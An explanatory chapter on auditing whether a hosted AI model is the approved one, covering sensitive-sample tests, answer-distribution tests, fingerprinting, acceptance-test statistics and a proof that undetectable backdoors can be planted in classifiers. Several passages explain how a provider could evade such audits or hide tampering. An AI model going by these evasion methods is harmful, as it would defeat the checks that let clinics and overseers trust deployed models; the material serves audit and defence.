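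*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that in practice one can often recover a network's weights from queries, up to the order and scaling of its neurons, if no other weight changes leave its function unchanged. This weakens the point about finite tests, since any practical method uses a finite number of queries. An auditor who knows the architecture can learn far more from well-chosen inputs than from the same number of random ones.

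These results concern fully connected ReLU networks, which are much simpler than current language models. They also apply only if the system is such a network. A dishonest provider could add a separate rule that intercepts one particular message, and no finite set of queries is guaranteed to include that message. Glukhov's point about behaviour therefore still holds for a hosted model.

Stating the rule would also make approvals clearer. The clinic's auditor could approve one exact file and say which differences are acceptable in other versions. For example, a quantized copy might count as the approved model only if it passes the acceptance test on chest pain.

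## Testing behaviour instead of comparing hashes

If the clinic's provider keeps its weights secret and offers no attestation, the auditor has nothing to hash but can still send the service questions and examine the answers. The hard part of an identity test is choosing the questions, because a tampered model may answer almost every ordinary question as the original would.

### Inputs that react to small changes in the weights

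*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed an early solution for image-recognition networks. In its scenario, a customer uploads a network to a cloud service and later wants to know whether the service still runs the same weights. Before uploading, the customer prepares a few "sensitive samples", images whose outputs depend strongly on the weights, and stores the network's outputs for them. Later the customer sends these images to the service and compares the results with the stored outputs.

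Suppose a network with weights W gives the output f(W, x) for an image x, and someone changes the weights by a small amount ΔW. The output then changes by roughly

f(W + ΔW, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) · ΔW

The customer does not know ΔW in advance, and so looks for an image with large derivatives overall. He and colleagues define the sensitivity of an image as

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

which is the sum of the squared derivatives of all outputs with respect to all the weights considered. The software starts with an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase S. It stops before the image looks unusual, because a provider who recognised a test image could answer it with the original network.

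The network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂) from the previous section shows why this works. Someone could tamper with the first unit's weight for x₂ unnoticed if x₂ were zero in every test. The derivative of the output with respect to that weight is 3x₂, which is 0 for the inputs (2, 0) and 3 for (2, 1). Over all six weights, S is 40 for (2, 0) and 70 for (2, 1), so the method would choose the second. If someone raises the weight by 0.1, the output for (2, 0) stays at 6, but the output for (2, 1) rises from 4 to 4.3.

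Testing with a single image can miss changes, because a ReLU unit that outputs 0 hides small changes to its weights. For example, the second unit is inactive for the inputs (2, −1), so a small change to any of its weights has no effect. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 candidate images and choose a few that together activate as many units as possible. In a face-recognition network, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 units.

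They tested the method on networks that they had altered in several ways. The table shows how often at least one image received a different label:

| Change to the network | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger in a face-recognition network | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
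| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% |

Two ordinary images detected the first kind of stop-sign tampering only 10.6% of the time. When the service returned the three most likely labels instead of one, a single sensitive image detected every change in the table.

None of these images had to contain the attacker's trigger, because retraining the network to respond to the trigger also slightly changes its outputs for other images. But the percentages mostly reflect different selections of images, apparently with one altered network per attack, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would detect other attacks. He and colleagues calculated the sensitivity only for the last layer, because all the attacks they knew of changed it. An attacker who obtained the test images could train the altered network to give the same answers to them as the original.

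The method raised no false alarms because the networks always gave the same output for the same image. But it cannot tell an approved update from tampering, so the customer has to prepare new images after every update, just as an exact hash needs a new reference digest.

Some language model inputs are similarly sensitive, because a small change in the weights can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses these "border inputs" to monitor services. Rounding can also reverse the order, so the auditor has to compare how often each token appears over many requests. If a service also reveals token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that requests for a single token are enough. Its test compares average log probabilities over time and can detect one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

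### Testing image generators

An image generator normally produces a different picture each time, even for the same prompt, so a stored picture is useless as a reference. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PromptLA*, compare collections of pictures instead. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the software fits a normal distribution to the features from each generator. It then calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

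β = KL(P‖Q) / KL(P‖P′) − 1

P and P′ come from two separate sets of pictures by the original generator, and Q comes from a set by the suspect one. If Q diverges from P no more than P′ does, β is about 0. If the divergence from P is 6 for Q and 4 for P′, β is 0.5, which is above the alarm thresholds of 0.25 and 0.3 that the researchers tried.

Some prompts reveal a given change much better than others. PromptLA takes prompts five at a time from a set of 50 and generates a few pictures for each. After several rounds, it drops the prompts that distinguish the two generators significantly less well than the best prompt does, so it generates fewer pictures from unhelpful prompts.

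The researchers tested 13 modifications of four generators, including fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights and reverting to an older version. Their method's average AUC was about 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the best method they adapted from research on tracing generated images. Its AUC fell to about 0.7 with the smallest amount of noise.

These averages don't reflect PromptLA's high rate of false alarms. One version flagged the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 10% of trials, and the other in 25%. The test keeps trying prompts until one exceeds the threshold, which gives an intact generator many chances to fail. To clear an intact generator, the first version needed 1,645 pictures on average, which takes over two hours at five seconds per picture.

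### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the identity of a language model as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the reference model and from the service, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues measure the distance between the samples with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

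MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, E is the average over all such pairs, and k is the similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token or character.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 40% of positions on average, two answers from the service at 44%, and one of each at 38%. The distance is

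0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.08.

To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 0.08 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals. It also detected fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the test prompts. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, and after a single pass through them, the test detected the change more than half the time using passages from Wikipedia. Even a fine-tune about one drug might leave traces in a model's other answers, unless the attacker trains it to keep those answers the same.

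In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one company's version of one of four Llama models. They accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as honest. Eleven endpoints differed from both, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Testing an endpoint on one task cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that they did not share the results with any provider before publication.)

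Failing the test doesn't necessarily mean that an endpoint gives worse answers or that its provider is dishonest. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But its answers varied less than the reference model's, so different sampling settings may explain part of the distance. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

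An auditor without the reference weights can use the service's own answers from the day of the approval as the reference sample. Comparing later answers with this sample would show whether the service had changed since then, but not whether it was running the advertised model on that day.

### Rank-based tests and partial substitution

A dishonest provider might notice that somebody keeps asking the same 25 questions and send those requests to the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by asking the service each question only once and taking the questions from real conversations.

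For each question, the auditor generates 100 answers with the reference model, then scores these and the service's answer by how unlikely their tokens are under that model. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.73. If the service runs the reference model, its ranks over many questions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ranks that bunch together mean it is running something else.

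Zhu and colleagues compared this with Gao's test, using 100 requests for each. They also simulated a provider that sends only some of its requests to a quantized substitute. The table shows the detection rate, averaged over all shares of substituted requests from 0 to 100%:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Gao's test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
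| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests allow a 5% false-alarm rate, so a score of about 0.05 is no better than chance. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit copies. The rank-based test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that remove a model's safety restrictions, scoring at least 0.858.

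Gao's test can also react to trivial differences. It flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they put the space back, the detection rate of Gao's test fell to 21%.

Honest providers also differ in ways that change the answers more than a missing space does. They choose different temperatures, add penalties for repeated words or put their own system prompt first, often without saying so. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for all of this and still detect a provider that sends only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. They score each answer by how surprising it is to the reference model:

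z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance of the surprise that the model would produce at that point. The software first looks for the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which shift every score a little. An answer from another model still tends to stand out after this adjustment, so the software counts the answers with z above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than the reference model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

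Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, based on the providers' descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting. None failed more than 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the requests went to a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The rank-based test and Gao's test, which Mei and colleagues had adapted to accept the same honest configurations, detected nothing.

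This tolerance lets some substitutes pass. With longer answers, the method almost never detected the previous release of the same model, as served by its developer. On short answers, it also passed endpoints that used 4-bit weights. Leaving configurations out of the honest set can instead make honest endpoints fail. When the set didn't include repetition penalties, the developer's own endpoint failed 27% of the audits on short answers.

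Other researchers look for habits that distinguish one model from another, an approach known as behavioural fingerprinting. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers, because each model has its own biases. Their method, IRIS, can also estimate what share of requests goes to a known substitute. Suppose 2% of the real model's answers look untypical, compared with 42% of the substitute's. If 10% of the service's answers look untypical, the estimated share is

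(0.10 − 0.02) / (0.42 − 0.02) = 20%.

When a substitute answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. This average leaves out pairs of models that were too similar to tell apart. *KBF* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to AI agents by comparing how often they choose each tool in a given situation.

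### Acceptance tests after an update

An improved model should fail an identity test but can still pass an acceptance test. The auditor can therefore rerun the same acceptance tests on every version instead of writing new ones.

Suppose the clinic's provider announces a version trained on new medical guidelines and signs its digest. When the auditor approved the old version, they recorded its digest, saved some of its answers and collected 3,000 descriptions of symptoms that call for emergency care. They now repeat all three checks:

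| Check | Result | What the clinic may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest | changed, and matches the signed one | the provider released a different file |
| Identity test | chance would explain the difference one time in 1,000 | the answers really have changed |
| Acceptance tests | all 3,000 correct | the new version very probably meets this requirement on cases like these |

The first two results are no reason to reject the update, since a new version is supposed to differ from the old one. The clinic can use the new version to recognise emergencies, but the auditor also has to repeat the drug interaction tests, because the changed digest means that the old version's passing results no longer carry over.

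Passing the acceptance tests does not show that the change was authorised. An intruder's version might recognise every emergency but recommend a certain drug to other patients. Without the announcement and the signature, the clinic should ask the provider what changed, however good the test results are.

The auditor tests the service as patients use it, with its system prompt, chat template and filters, so acceptance tests can also reveal harmful changes that a hash of the weights misses.

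A variant of Gao's test falls between the two kinds of functional test. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, the auditor can compare only the share of answers each model gets right. The result no longer depends on wording, but a model that has become more accurate will still fail. That model would pass an acceptance test, which only sets a minimum.

### What 3,000 correct answers show

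If a model fails on a share p of all cases, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. If four of the 3,000 answers were wrong, the limit would be about 0.3%. Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high, because if 10,000 patients a year describe such symptoms, about ten would get wrong answers.

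The tests have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 100 cases and had a program rephrase each one 30 times, the model may respond the same way to all 30 versions of a case. At worst, the 3,000 versions count as only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of cases that the auditor sampled. Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients write in Turkish and all the test cases are in English. The model could fail every one of these patients and still answer all 3,000 test cases correctly, and running more tests in English would not reveal the problem. Its true failure rate would be at least 2%, twenty times the calculated limit.

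Random sampling is also unlikely to find very rare failures. The auditor can look for them deliberately, for example by testing unusual combinations of symptoms, but has to think of them first.

A provider that knows the test cases can also train the model on them. The model may then pass without having improved on similar cases, and the 3/n limit no longer applies because the cases are no longer a random sample. The auditor should keep the cases secret and use new ones after each update, since the provider sees every question that reaches its service. A provider that recognises the auditor's account, or a sudden burst of 3,000 questions about emergencies, could send those requests to a better model. Mixing the tests with ordinary traffic makes this harder.

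Identity tests have the same weakness. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

### Planted behaviour that queries cannot find

Better tests cannot fully solve this problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that lets them change its answer to any input by altering that input slightly. Even an auditor who can query both the clean model and the backdoored one would need an unrealistic amount of computing time to find an input on which they differ.

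The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It does not show that any model in use contains such a backdoor, or that attackers usually hide their changes this well. In He and colleagues' tests, for example, the tampering changed the model's outputs for other images enough for sensitive samples to detect it. A backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe causes no such detectable changes in the outputs, so sensitive samples, comparisons of answers and acceptance tests would all miss it.

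An exact hash can still detect a backdoor if a clean reference exists. If the developer published the digest of a clean model and an intruder later replaced the file with a backdoored version, the digests will differ even if the two models give very similar answers. The auditor does not need to know the trigger or run the model. For a hosted model, however, the digest has to come from attestation.

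The hash does not protect against the backdoor if the developer planted it before computing the first digest, and the digest of an old version cannot show whether an update is clean. No feasible number of queries can show this either, so the auditor has to rely on evidence of how the developer trained the new version.
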